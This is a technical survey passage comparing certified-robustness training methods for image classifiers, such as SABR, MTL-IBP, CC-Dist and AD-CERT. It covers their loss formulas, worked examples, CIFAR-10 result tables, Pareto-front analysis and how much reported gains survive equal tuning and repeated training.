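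### Mixing attacks with bounds

Complete verifiers can prove much more than IBP, so training only has to produce a network that branch-and-bound can verify. Most methods since 2022 therefore give IBP less weight and compute the rest of the loss on adversarial examples.

De Palma et al. (2024) formalised this idea as an expressive loss, which rises continuously from $L_{\text{adv}}$ to $L_{\text{IBP}}$ as its parameter $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Between these endpoints, the loss can be above or below the true worst-case loss, so researchers call it unsound. This doesn't weaken any certificate, because a verifier produces the proofs after training.

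#### SABR

SABR's small box around an attacked image has radius $\tau\varepsilon$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and IBP bounds the leads over this box only:

$$L_{\text{SABR}} = \ell\big(\underline{z}_{\text{IBP}} \text{ over } B_{\tau\varepsilon}(c)\big).$$

The centre $c$ is the attacked image, moved inwards if necessary to keep the box inside the original ball. At $\tau = 0$ the box is a single point and SABR becomes adversarial training, while at $\tau = 1$ the box covers the whole ball and SABR becomes IBP training.

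The network that IBP failed to verify in the previous section shows why a small box helps. Its margin is $1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. If an attack finds one of the worst points, $x = 1$, and $\tau = 0.2$, the box runs from 0.6 to 1. The second ReLU is zero throughout this box, so IBP gives the exact minimum of 0.5. As $\tau$ grows past 0.5, the box includes negative values and the bound falls steadily to −0.5. However, the attack may miss the worst point, and if that point lies outside the small box, the loss will be too low.

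At 2/255, De Palma uses a $\tau$ of 0.01, so the box extends only 0.02 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale on either side of its centre. The original SABR weakens IBP further at this budget by multiplying the bounds by a constant below 1 at each ReLU.

#### CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP

Three other losses compute IBP bounds for the whole ball and give them a small weight:

- CC-IBP averages the leads and then computes the loss: $\ell\big((1-\alpha)\,z(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline{z}\big)$.
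- MTL-IBP computes both losses and then averages them: $(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$.
- Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses: $L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha} \cdot L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$.

Suppose there are two classes, the margin under attack is +1, IBP guarantees a margin of only −20, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The adversarial loss is 0.313 and the IBP loss is 20. CC-IBP mixes the margins to get 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−20) = −0.05, which gives a loss of about 0.72. MTL-IBP mixes the losses instead, which gives 0.95 × 0.313 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.30. Exp-IBP gives about 0.39.

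The next table also shows how fast each loss falls as either margin improves. Gradient descent follows these rates, so they indicate which margin training will improve more.

| Loss | Value | Fall per unit of attack margin | Fall per unit of IBP margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CC-IBP | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.026 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.30 | 0.26 | 0.050 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.001 |

For this image, the MTL-IBP loss is about twice as sensitive to the IBP margin as the CC-IBP loss and about fifty times as sensitive as the Exp-IBP loss, so the same $\alpha$ has a different effect in each method. At the same $\alpha$, the MTL-IBP loss is also never lower than the CC-IBP loss, because cross-entropy is convex, which means the loss at an average of two points is at most the average of the losses at those points.

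The tuned values partly compensate for this difference. At 2/255, De Palma uses an $\alpha$ of 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP. On the example image, these settings give losses of 0.37 and 0.39, which fall by 0.003 and 0.004 per unit of IBP margin. This suggests why the two methods often produce similar networks, though one invented image can't show that they are interchangeable.

Even a weight of 1% or less can matter, because IBP margins can be very negative. At 8/255, De Palma uses 0.5 for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP and 0.7 for SABR, between 50 and 125 times as much as at 2/255. Training at the larger budget therefore stays much closer to plain IBP.

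For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's attack takes eight steps and searches a ball 2.1 times as wide as the one the verifier checks. It can therefore find a higher loss than any in the smaller ball, so $L_{\text{adv}}$ is no longer strictly a lower bound. Kaulen and colleagues compare the effect to SABR's shrinking of bounds at each ReLU, since both shift the emphasis towards the adversarial part.

Mixing also slows training. According to the formulas for training time that Melis and colleagues list, an IBP step takes about twice as long as an ordinary training step. With an eight-step attack, an adversarial training step takes about nine times as long as an ordinary one, and a SABR or MTL-IBP step takes about ten times as long.

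### Dividing the layers between bounds and attacks

COLT, a 2020 method by Balunović and Vechev, combines bounds on the early layers of the network with attacks on the later ones. It computes a region that contains every value the early layers can output for the allowed images. An attack then searches that region for the values that most increase the network's loss, and COLT trains the remaining layers on them. It repeats this procedure at successively deeper layers.

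TAPS also splits the network in two, using IBP for the first part and a PGD attack for the second. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so their errors partly cancel. Unlike COLT, TAPS passes gradients from the attack back through the bounds, so both parts train together. It also runs a separate attack for each class. STAPS adds SABR's small box to TAPS. These methods take much longer to train. With ten classes and eight attack steps, the formulas from Melis and colleagues would give about 46 times the ordinary training time for TAPS and 55 times for STAPS, if both parts of the network took equal time.

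IBP-R takes a simpler approach. It trains on attacked images and adds a penalty for ReLUs that IBP cannot prove to be always on or always off:

$$L_{\text{IBP-R}} = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_j \max(0, u_j)\,\max(0, -l_j).$$

Here $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the ends of the range at ReLU $j$. A range from −0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.24 to the sum, while a range entirely on one side of zero adds nothing. Each product is twice the area of the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the upper line that CROWN uses, so a smaller penalty leaves less looseness for a verifier to remove. A larger $\lambda$ makes the network easier to verify. IBP-R is not an expressive loss because no value of $\lambda$ turns it into plain IBP training.

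### Learning from an attack-resistant teacher

CC-Dist and AD-CERT, both from 2026, add knowledge distillation to the mixture of attacks and bounds, so that a student network also learns from an adversarially trained teacher. They differ in what the student is trained to match in the teacher.

#### CC-Dist

In CC-Dist, De Palma has the student imitate the teacher's features, the 512 numbers that enter the last layer of CNN7. Let $h$ be the student's features and $h^t$ the teacher's. The loss is

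$$L_{\text{CC-IBP}}(\alpha) + \gamma \sum_i \max\Big\{\big(\underline{h}_i(\alpha) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2,\; \big(\overline{h}_i(\alpha) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2\Big\},$$

where $\gamma$ (De Palma's $\beta$) controls the teacher's influence. The two ends of each student range mix the feature value under attack with IBP's lower and upper bounds:

$$\underline{h}(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline{h}_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad \overline{h}(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\overline{h}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

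Suppose the teacher's value for one feature is 1.0, the student's value under attack is 0.8 and IBP's range is 0 to 6. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the mixed range is 0.792 to 0.852. The end further from the teacher's value is 0.208 away, so this feature adds $0.208^2 \approx 0.043$ to the sum. With $\alpha = 1$ it would add $5^2 = 25$, and training would mostly push the student toward narrower ranges.

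De Palma reasons that adversarial training probably learns a better representation of the images, and that CC-IBP can keep the student verifiable while it learns some of that representation. He uses the same $\alpha$ in both parts of the loss because the last layer is linear. CC-IBP's mixed leads are therefore a linear function of the mixed features, and both parts act on the same quantities. Training the teacher takes about 37 minutes, compared with about four and a half hours for the student.

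De Palma also tested which parts of the design matter at 2/255. The table shows how each change affected the scores, in percentage points:

| Change to CC-Dist | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teacher trained on unaltered images | −0.07 | −2.08 |
| Features from one layer earlier | −0.71 | −1.49 |
| Outputs instead of features | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Teacher shown the attacked image | −0.16 | −0.45 |
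| No IBP bounds in the feature term | +0.19 | −0.38 |

Each variant was trained only once. De Palma's repeated runs of CC-Dist imply that two identical runs would typically differ by 0.3 to 0.4 points in certified accuracy, so the last two changes may have no real effect. The effect of the first change is far too large to be chance. With a teacher trained without attacks, the student kept its clean accuracy but had lower certified accuracy than a network trained with CC-IBP and no teacher. This suggests that the student benefits from the robustness of the teacher's features, not merely from having a teacher.

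#### AD-CERT

In AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues have the student imitate the teacher's output probabilities. A standard function called softmax converts the ten logits into probabilities $P$. The loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad \text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The teacher receives the unaltered image and the student receives an attacked version, so the student learns to match the teacher's unattacked output even when under attack. The IBP part is the same as in MTL-IBP and doesn't involve the teacher.

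Melis and colleagues show that the first part is equivalent to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. This changes how far training pushes the logits apart. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If the teacher instead gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 9%, the teacher's part of the loss is lowest when the student's "cat" logit exceeds its "dog" logit by log(0.90/0.09) = log 10, or about 2.3. Once the student reaches that margin, this part of the loss stops pushing the two logits apart.

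Melis and colleagues argue that a finite target makes the adversarial part of the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP. The mathematics of the target is certain, but the link to better certificates is a hypothesis. They also note that AD-CERT is not strictly an expressive loss, because its first part is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

The evidence for showing the student attacked images is stronger. At 2/255, with the IBP part removed, a student that matched the teacher only on unaltered images reached 89.89% clean accuracy but 30.72% under AutoAttack. A student that matched it on attacked images reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 73.62% under AutoAttack. Matching a robust teacher on unaltered images was therefore not enough to make the student robust.

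Another variant restored the IBP part and trained the student to match the teacher on both kinds of image. Its clean accuracy was 0.66 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its certified accuracy was 0.84 points lower. The choice of images for distillation may therefore affect the balance too, although each result comes from one run.

De Palma found that distilling features worked better than distilling outputs, while Melis and colleagues had more success with outputs. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the two methods distilled outputs differently. In De Palma's test, the student's mixture of attacked and IBP leads had to match the teacher, so the bounds were part of the distillation. He also divided the logits by 20 before computing probabilities, which makes them more similar across classes. AD-CERT, the method from Melis and colleagues, does neither. In their direct comparison,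 AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist, but their copy of CC-Dist scored well below De Palma's own.

### What happens as alpha changes

Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT on TinyImageNet at a budget of 1/255, using eight values of $\alpha$ between 0.0005 and 0.05. As $\alpha$ fell, clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then dropped sharply. They report that earlier studies of SABR and other expressive losses found the same pattern.

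Scores for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from the same library fit this description. Plain IBP corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 1, AD-CERT uses 0.01, and its adversarially trained teacher has no IBP part at all. The three networks differ in other settings too, so this is only a rough substitute for a sweep:

| Network | IBP weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Share of attack survivors proved |
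|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP | 1 | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 99.8% |
| AD-CERT | 0.01 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 95.2% |
| Teacher | 0 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 0% |

Certified accuracy equals accuracy under attack multiplied by the share of surviving images that the verifier can prove robust. Reducing the IBP weight from 1 to 0.01 raises accuracy under attack by 12 points and lowers the provable share by less than five, so certified accuracy rises. Reducing the weight to zero raises accuracy under attack by another four points, but almost every proof fails. The provable share probably falls so steeply because each extra split can double the verifier's work, so moderately looser bounds could push many images past the time limit at once.

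At high values of $\alpha$, lowering it can therefore improve both accuracies. De Palma found this on TinyImageNet, where the $\alpha$ of 0.01 from earlier work had been too high for CC-IBP. He lowered it until certified accuracy was about to fall, and settled on 0.003. Lowering $\alpha$ past the peak in certified accuracy raises clean accuracy but reduces certified accuracy. Near the peak, this trade-off can be small. For his CC-Dist networks on the same dataset, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.005 to 0.003 raised clean accuracy from 43.78% to 44.08% and reduced certified accuracy from 27.88% to 27.40%.

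Sweeping $\alpha$ alone does not show everything a method can do, because other settings also shift the balance. De Palma, for example, penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights (an L1 penalty). IBP's radius formula uses these absolute values, so the penalty tends to tighten the bounds. Kaulen and colleagues search over the strength of this penalty together with $\alpha$ or $\tau$, the attack's radius and step size, the training budget and the length of the schedule. They found that these settings interact in complicated ways, so the best $\alpha$ under one combination may be poor under another.

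## Which pairs of clean and certified accuracy have been reported, and which are unbeaten?

In 2021, IBP training gave about 67% clean and 53% certified accuracy. The best networks published by June 2026 have between 79% and 82% clean accuracy and between 64% and 65% certified accuracy. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy, SABR with new training settings has the highest clean accuracy, and CC-Dist lies between them. None of the results listed below beats any of these three on both scores.

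### The reported results

The table covers ReLU networks with deterministic proofs. It leaves out special architectures such as SortNet, and randomised smoothing, whose guarantees hold only with high probability. It also omits some repeat runs and variants that a listed result beats on both clean and certified accuracy. De Palma and Kaulen and colleagues collected most of the earlier results in their comparisons.

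"Single" means the source gives one pair of scores without an average. "Retuned" marks networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained after an automated search for better settings. They report two of these networks for each method.

| Method | Date | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Verifier | Runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 2020 | 71.52 | 53.97 | Incomplete | Single |
| IBP | 2021 | 66.84 | 52.85 | Incomplete | Single |
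| SABR | 2023 | 79.24 | 62.84 | Complete | Single |
| STAPS | 2023 | 79.76 | 62.98 | Complete | Single |
| MTL-IBP | 2024 | 80.11 | 63.24 | OVAL, 1,800 s | Single |
| CC-IBP | 2024 | 80.09 | 63.78 | OVAL, 1,800 s | Single |
| IBP, width study | 2024 | 68.06 | 56.18 | Complete | Single |
| IBP-R, width study | 2024 | 80.46 | 62.03 | Complete | Single |
| SABR, width study | 2024 | 79.89 | 63.28 | Complete | Single |
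| IBP, CTBENCH | 2025 | 67.49 | 55.99 | Complete | Single |
| CROWN-IBP, CTBENCH | 2025 | 67.60 | 57.11 | Complete | Single |
| SABR, CTBENCH | 2025 | 77.86 | 63.61 | Complete | Single |
| TAPS or STAPS, CTBENCH | 2025 | 77.05 | 64.21 | Complete | Single |
| MTL-IBP, CTBENCH | 2025 | 78.82 | 64.41 | Complete | Single |
| CC-Dist, first run | Feb 2026 | 81.55 | 64.60 | OVAL, 600 s | Single |
| CC-Dist, average | Feb 2026 | 81.59 | 64.43 | OVAL, 600 s | Mean of six |
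| CC-Dist₀ | Feb 2026 | 81.74 | 64.22 | OVAL, 600 s | Single |
| SABR-Dist | Feb 2026 | 81.22 | 64.33 | OVAL, 600 s | Mean of four |
| MTL-Dist | Feb 2026 | 81.69 | 64.09 | OVAL, 600 s | Mean of four |
| IBP-R-Dist | Feb 2026 | 80.96 | 61.74 | OVAL, 600 s | Mean of four |
| IBP, retuned | June 2026 | 71.40 | 55.54 | alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,000 s | Single |
| IBP, retuned | June 2026 | 69.18 | 55.99 | alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,000 s | Single |
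| CROWN-IBP, retuned | June 2026 | 76.78 | 59.86 | alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,000 s | Single |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | June 2026 | 76.33 | 60.94 | alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,000 s | Single |
| SABR, retuned | June 2026 | 81.96 | 64.11 | alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,000 s | Single |
| SABR, retuned | June 2026 | 80.15 | 64.44 | alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,000 s | Single |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | June 2026 | 79.95 | 63.99 | alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,000 s | Single |
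| MTL-IBP, retuned | June 2026 | 79.87 | 64.54 | alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,000 s | Single |
| AD-CERT | June 2026 | 79.21 | 65.08 | alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,000 s | Single |
| RSLAD-CERT | June 2026 | 79.87 | 64.36 | alpha-beta-CROWN, 1,000 s | Single |

CC-Dist₀ is CC-Dist without IBP bounds in the feature term. SABR-Dist, MTL-Dist and IBP-R-Dist add the same kind of teacher to three older methods. RSLAD-CERT is AD-CERT with a student that also matches the teacher on unaltered images.

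The "width study" rows come from Mao and colleagues' work on IBP bounds, which found that widening a network raised certified accuracy and deepening it did not. De Palma took the best result he could find for each method, whatever the architecture, and does not list each network's width. All three pairs may therefore come from networks larger than the standard CNN7.

Sources disagree about the certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP in *CTBENCH*, though neither value is close to the front. Kaulen and colleagues list 57.11%, while De Palma lists 53.97% with the same clean accuracy. The lower figure is probably a copying error, since it is identical to the certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP from 2020. It is also below the 55.99% of plain IBP, otherwise the lowest among the methods in *CTBENCH*.

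The accuracies reported for MTL-IBP depend on what the tuning aimed to maximize. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original work tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, while *CTBENCH* tuned for certified accuracy alone. The *CTBENCH* network has 1.17 points more certified accuracy and 1.29 points less clean accuracy, so neither network beats the other. Ranked by certified accuracy, the *CTBENCH* network would look like an improvement, although it could equally be a different point on the same trade-off.

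### Which changes brought the large gains

The biggest gain came from combining attacks with bounds in training. De Palma lists how much several methods improved on the best earlier result. Subtracting SABR's improvement from SABR's scores gives an earlier best of 78.19% clean and 61.97% certified accuracy, probably from IBP-R, a 2022 method that adds a penalty on uncertain ReLUs to adversarial training. The next table starts with the change from IBP to that result.

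| Step | Change in clean accuracy | Change in certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| IBP (2021) to the best result before SABR | +11.35 | +9.12 |
| Best earlier result to SABR (2023) | +1.05 | +0.87 |
| SABR to STAPS (2023) | +0.52 | +0.14 |
| SABR in the width study to CC-IBP (2024) | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| CC-IBP to CC-Dist (February 2026), averages | +1.76 | +0.92 |
| Original SABR to retuned SABR (June 2026) | +2.72 | +1.27 |
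| MTL-IBP in CTBENCH to AD-CERT (June 2026) | +0.39 | +0.67 |

The gains from these steps can't be added together, because the steps start from different networks. The first step was by far the largest, adding 1,135 correct answers and 912 proofs on the 10,000 test images.

The methods did not develop in as neat an order as the dates suggest. COLT had already combined attacks and bounds in 2020, a year before the IBP result in the table, and De Palma writes that IBP-R matched COLT's good performance at small budgets. Among methods that used bounds alone, CROWN-IBP had higher clean and certified accuracy in 2020 than IBP did in 2021, although with a different network and a longer training schedule.

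Part of the 9.12-point gain in certified accuracy comes from better verification, because the 2021 figure was obtained with an incomplete verifier. But even if a complete verifier had certified the retrained IBP network at 57.50%, its accuracy under attack, a gain of 4.47 points would remain. The gain in clean accuracy does not depend on the verifier.

SABR also has a large lead over IBP under common conditions. In *CTBENCH*, which used complete verification for both methods, SABR leads by 10.37 points in clean accuracy and 7.62 points in certified accuracy. When the retuned networks with the highest clean accuracy for each method are compared, SABR leads by 10.56 and 8.57 points, respectively.

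Attacks may not explain all of this, however. Retuned CROWN-IBP, which trains without attacks, reaches 76.78% clean and 59.86% certified accuracy, about halfway from retuned IBP to retuned SABR on both scores. Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP did best at 2/255 when training kept much of its weight on the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds until the end, instead of moving entirely to IBP. They also found that changing gradually from the clean loss to the bound-based loss was crucial, although later work had dropped this step. Some of the apparent advantage of newer methods therefore came from poor settings for the older ones.

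The evidence for the gain from CC-Dist is better than for most of the small steps. De Palma trained both CC-Dist and CC-IBP six times with the same code, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages do not overlap on either score. Adding a teacher also helped the other three methods, on averages of four runs:

- SABR gained 1.84 points of clean accuracy and 0.79 points of certified accuracy.
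- MTL-IBP gained 1.82 and 0.88 points.
- IBP-R gained 1.41 and 0.90 points.

All three gains in clean accuracy are statistically clear by the same test. For certified accuracy, only the MTL-IBP gain is clear, because the intervals overlap for SABR and IBP-R. Still, four methods improved by similar amounts, so the teacher is unlikely to help only one loss.

These gains also make verification slower. From timings on 500 images, De Palma estimates that the full test set takes about 30 hours for CC-Dist and 20 hours for CC-IBP. The CC-Dist figures use a limit of 600 seconds per image, while the original CC-IBP and MTL-IBP results used 1,800 seconds, so the shorter limit cannot explain CC-Dist's lead.

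### How the front changed in 2026

To find the Pareto front, one can sort the networks from highest to lowest clean accuracy, then go down the list and keep each network whose certified accuracy is higher than that of every network above it. For each dropped network, some network above it has higher clean accuracy and certified accuracy at least as high.

Applied to the results up to the end of 2025, the procedure keeps four:

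1. IBP-R from the width study, with 80.46% clean and 62.03% certified accuracy.
2. The original MTL-IBP, with 80.11% and 63.24%.
3. CC-IBP, with 80.09% and 63.78%.
4. MTL-IBP from *CTBENCH*, with 78.82% and 64.41%.

The width study therefore contributed one of the four points on this older front. In February 2026, CC-Dist's first run beat all four in both clean and certified accuracy. For a few months, CC-Dist and its variant CC-Dist₀ were the only unbeaten networks in the table.

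The June 2026 results extended the front in both directions. Leaving averages aside for the moment, because they do not describe a single network, the procedure now runs as follows:

1. Retuned SABR comes first, since its 81.96% is the highest clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 64.11%.
2. CC-Dist₀ has 81.74% clean accuracy. It stays because its certified accuracy of 64.22% is higher than SABR's.
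3. CC-Dist has 81.55% clean accuracy and stays with 64.60%.
4. Every remaining network has lower clean accuracy than CC-Dist, so it needs more than 64.60% certified accuracy to stay. Only AD-CERT has that, with 65.08%.

The front therefore has four points from three methods. Retuned MTL-IBP, with 79.87% clean and 64.54% certified accuracy, is not on it because CC-Dist is 1.68 points higher in clean accuracy and 0.06 points, or six images, higher in certified accuracy. No other listed single network beats retuned MTL-IBP on both scores. AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy, while retuned SABR has higher clean accuracy, at 81.96%, but lower certified accuracy.

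Retuned MTL-IBP would be unbeaten again if CC-Dist were represented by the average of its six runs, because its certified accuracy of 64.54% is slightly higher than that average, 64.43%. This comparison favours retuned MTL-IBP, which is a single network picked from a search. The 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist's average runs from 64.19% to 64.67%, so the certified scores don't show which method is better. Retuned MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is clearly lower, by more than 1.7 points, which is a large loss for a possible gain of 0.11 points in certified accuracy.

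The front technically includes networks with almost no certified accuracy. CC-Dist's adversarially trained teacher, for example, is unbeaten because no network in the table matches its clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues exclude such networks from their search by requiring at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy, which is also a sensible limit for comparing published results.

### How much clean accuracy a certified point costs

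Clean accuracy varies by 2.75 points across the unbeaten networks, while certified accuracy varies by only 0.97 points.

| Network | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Clean change from row above | Certified change from row above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | | |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | +2.34 | −0.48 |
| CC-Dist₀ | 81.74 | 64.22 | +0.19 | −0.38 |
| SABR, retuned | 81.96 | 64.11 | +0.22 | −0.11 |

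CC-Dist classifies 234 more test images correctly than AD-CERT but certifies 48 fewer, a loss of about 0.2 points of certified accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained. Retuned SABR classifies 41 more images correctly than CC-Dist but certifies 49 fewer, a loss of about 1.2 points for each point gained, which is nearly six times as much.

These rates show which network suits which user. Suppose someone values a point of certified accuracy as much as $\lambda$ points of clean accuracy, and so ranks networks by

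$$\text{clean} + \lambda \cdot \text{certified}.$$

CC-Dist has the highest score of the three when $\lambda$ is between about 0.84 and 4.9. Above that range, AD-CERT beats it because $0.48\lambda$ is greater than 2.34. Below it, retuned SABR beats CC-Dist because $0.49\lambda$ is less than 0.41. With equal weights, CC-Dist scores 146.15, retuned SABR 146.07 and AD-CERT 144.29.

No single network beats CC-Dist₀ on both accuracies, but it never comes first on this score. Using CC-Dist for a randomly chosen 54% of images and retuned SABR for the other 46% would, on average, match CC-Dist₀'s clean accuracy of 81.74% and give 64.37% certified accuracy, 0.15 points more than CC-Dist₀. CC-Dist₀ is therefore hardly a useful option, even though it is on the front.

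Small changes in the scores would change these rates a lot. Melis and colleagues also report a certified accuracy of 65.20% for AD-CERT. With that figure, moving from AD-CERT to CC-Dist would lower certified accuracy by 0.60 points instead of 0.48, and the front would span 1.09 points. Kaulen and colleagues count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds half a point. By that standard, the gap in clean accuracy between AD-CERT and CC-Dist is significant, but the gaps in clean and certified accuracy between CC-Dist and retuned SABR are not.

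### What could still move the front

Better verification might be enough to remove AD-CERT from the front. CC-Dist has 70.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 64.60% certified accuracy, so up to 611 images might be robust but unproven, compared with 331 for AD-CERT. If a better verifier proved 49 of CC-Dist's 611 images and none of AD-CERT's, CC-Dist would lead on both clean and certified accuracy. AD-CERT would probably gain some proofs too, but it has less room to improve.

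CC-Dist's place on the front depends on closely reproducing its original training. When Melis and colleagues trained it in the *CTBENCH* library with the same teacher as AD-CERT, they got 81.04% clean accuracy and only 59.80% certified accuracy. They kept De Palma's IBP weight and his penalty on large weights, and identified the teacher as the main remaining difference. De Palma had trained several candidate teachers and chosen one based on how well the resulting students scored.

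The copy's certified accuracy is lower mainly because fewer of its images are proved robust. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 69.97%, less than a point below the original's, but only about 85% of the images that survive the attack have a proof, compared with 91% for the original. This suggests that the teacher affects how easy the student is to verify, although the change of verifier may also play a part. De Palma's six runs are good evidence that his own setup reliably gives about 64.4% certified accuracy, but they don't show that CC-Dist would do so with another teacher. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might close the gap.

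No published comparison includes all three methods on the front. Melis and colleagues compare AD-CERT with CC-Dist, but not with the retuned networks of Kaulen and colleagues, which appeared in the same month. Kaulen and colleagues compare their networks with the original publications and *CTBENCH*, but not with CC-Dist or AD-CERT. They claim that retuned SABR surpasses previous results, which is true of the results they compare against, but CC-Dist has 0.49 points more certified accuracy.

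The front may also contain points that no table lists. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, released 145 trained networks from their fronts for all datasets and network designs. Their printed comparison includes only two networks per method, chosen to match older results, not to show the ends of each front. Any released SABR network with more than 81.96% clean accuracy and at least 40% certified accuracy would extend the front. Any MTL-IBP network with more than 65.08% certified accuracy would extend it at the other end. The release includes a file with every network's accuracies, so researchers can add the missing points without training or verifying anything.

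CC-Dist could also produce more points. In De Palma's plots for 2/255, clean accuracy keeps rising as the teacher's influence grows, even beyond the setting he chose, while certified accuracy eventually falls. Increasing the teacher's influence further would therefore produce networks with higher clean accuracy than his published one, and some might beat retuned SABR.

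## How much of a reported gain survives equal tuning and repeated training?

The three methods on the current front differ by less than a percentage point in certified accuracy, and for two of them the score comes from a single training run. Better settings or a lucky run could explain gaps that small. Two groups have retrained the main methods under common rules, and De Palma has trained several of them repeatedly with the same code. MTL-IBP kept about four-fifths of its lead over IBP. Its lead over CROWN-IBP shrank by more than half in one of the studies, and whether it ranked above or below SABR depended on the study.

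### A common schedule and a grid search

Papers on certified training often copy the scores of older methods from earlier publications, because retraining and verifying every model takes a lot of computing time. The copied scores may come from a different verifier or time limit. Mao and colleagues add that researchers tuned existing methods too little. They also say that earlier publications trained with three random seeds and reported only the best result. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images.

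Mao and colleagues trained every method in *CTBENCH* (ICML 2025) with one fixed seed and one schedule. At 2/255, they used the same 160 epochs and slow increase in the budget as De Palma. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, started at 0.0005 and fell to a fifth of its value at epoch 120 and again at epoch 140. They verified images with IBP and CROWN-IBP first, then gave MN-BaB up to 1,000 seconds on each remaining image.

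Each method was tuned with a grid search, which tries combinations from fixed lists of values. At 2/255, the lists include seven strengths of the L1 penalty, four weights for the robust loss relative to the clean loss, and perturbation budgets for training of 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the test budget. SABR did best with a 30% weight on the clean loss and a training budget of 3/255.

The table compares the tuned networks' results with the originally published ones, in percentage points. The last column gives the average certified accuracy over three seeds, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

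| Method | Change in clean accuracy | Change in certified accuracy | Certified, three seeds (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP | +0.65 | +3.14 | 55.32 ± 0.68 |
| CROWN-IBP | −3.92 | +3.14 | 56.69 ± 0.58 |
| SABR | −1.38 | +0.77 | 63.62 ± 0.22 |
| TAPS | −0.65 | −0.29 | 61.37 ± 0.09 |
| STAPS | −2.71 | +1.23 | 63.96 ± 0.27 |
| MTL-IBP | −1.29 | +1.17 | 64.00 ± 0.37 |

The two oldest methods gained the most certified accuracy, so the newer methods' lead shrank. Mao and colleagues stress this finding mainly for large budgets. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy fell from 0.47 to 0.13 points. At 2/255, it remained large, falling from 10.39 to 8.42 points.

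Only IBP improved in both certified and clean accuracy. Four methods gained certified accuracy but lost clean accuracy, so they may only have traded one for the other. TAPS lost a little of both.

IBP's gain, too, is only partly due to better training. The IBP-trained network in *CTBENCH* has a certified accuracy of 54.22% when verified with IBP alone, 54.57% with CROWN-IBP added and 55.99% with MN-BaB, a complete verifier. The original 52.85% came from an incomplete verifier, so complete verification probably accounts for 1.4 to 1.8 points of the 3.14-point gain.

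Tuning a single setting can change certified accuracy as much as a new method does. When Mao and colleagues varied only the L1 penalty for IBP, certified accuracy ranged from 54.11% to 55.99%. They could not separate the effect of tuning from that of their correction to batch normalisation, because the correction gave them more settings to tune.

### A search over the whole trade-off

The grid search still produced one network per method. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for a whole front using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. They chose the settings predicted to improve the front the most. They ran three searches of 100 trials for each method and merged the three fronts. The 300 trials per method are comparable to the grid searches in *CTBENCH*, which needed up to 250.

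During the search, they measured certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, using the slower verifiers only where the faster ones failed. They then verified the networks on the merged front with alpha-beta-CROWN. If the front had more than five networks, they grouped those with almost identical scores and verified only one from each group.

This shortcut is least reliable for MTL-IBP, for which the rank correlation between incomplete and complete scores was only 0.33. With ten networks, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance. The best MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* has a certified accuracy of 23.31% with IBP and CROWN-IBP, but 64.41% with MN-BaB. Kaulen and colleagues required at least 40% during the search, so such a network would have qualified only if CROWN raised the 23.31% by almost 17 points. Their search may therefore underestimate what MTL-IBP can do.

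Even so, every method did at least as well as in *CTBENCH* on both scores:

| Method | CTBENCH, clean / certified (%) | Retuned, clean / certified (%) | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | +1.69 / 0.00 |
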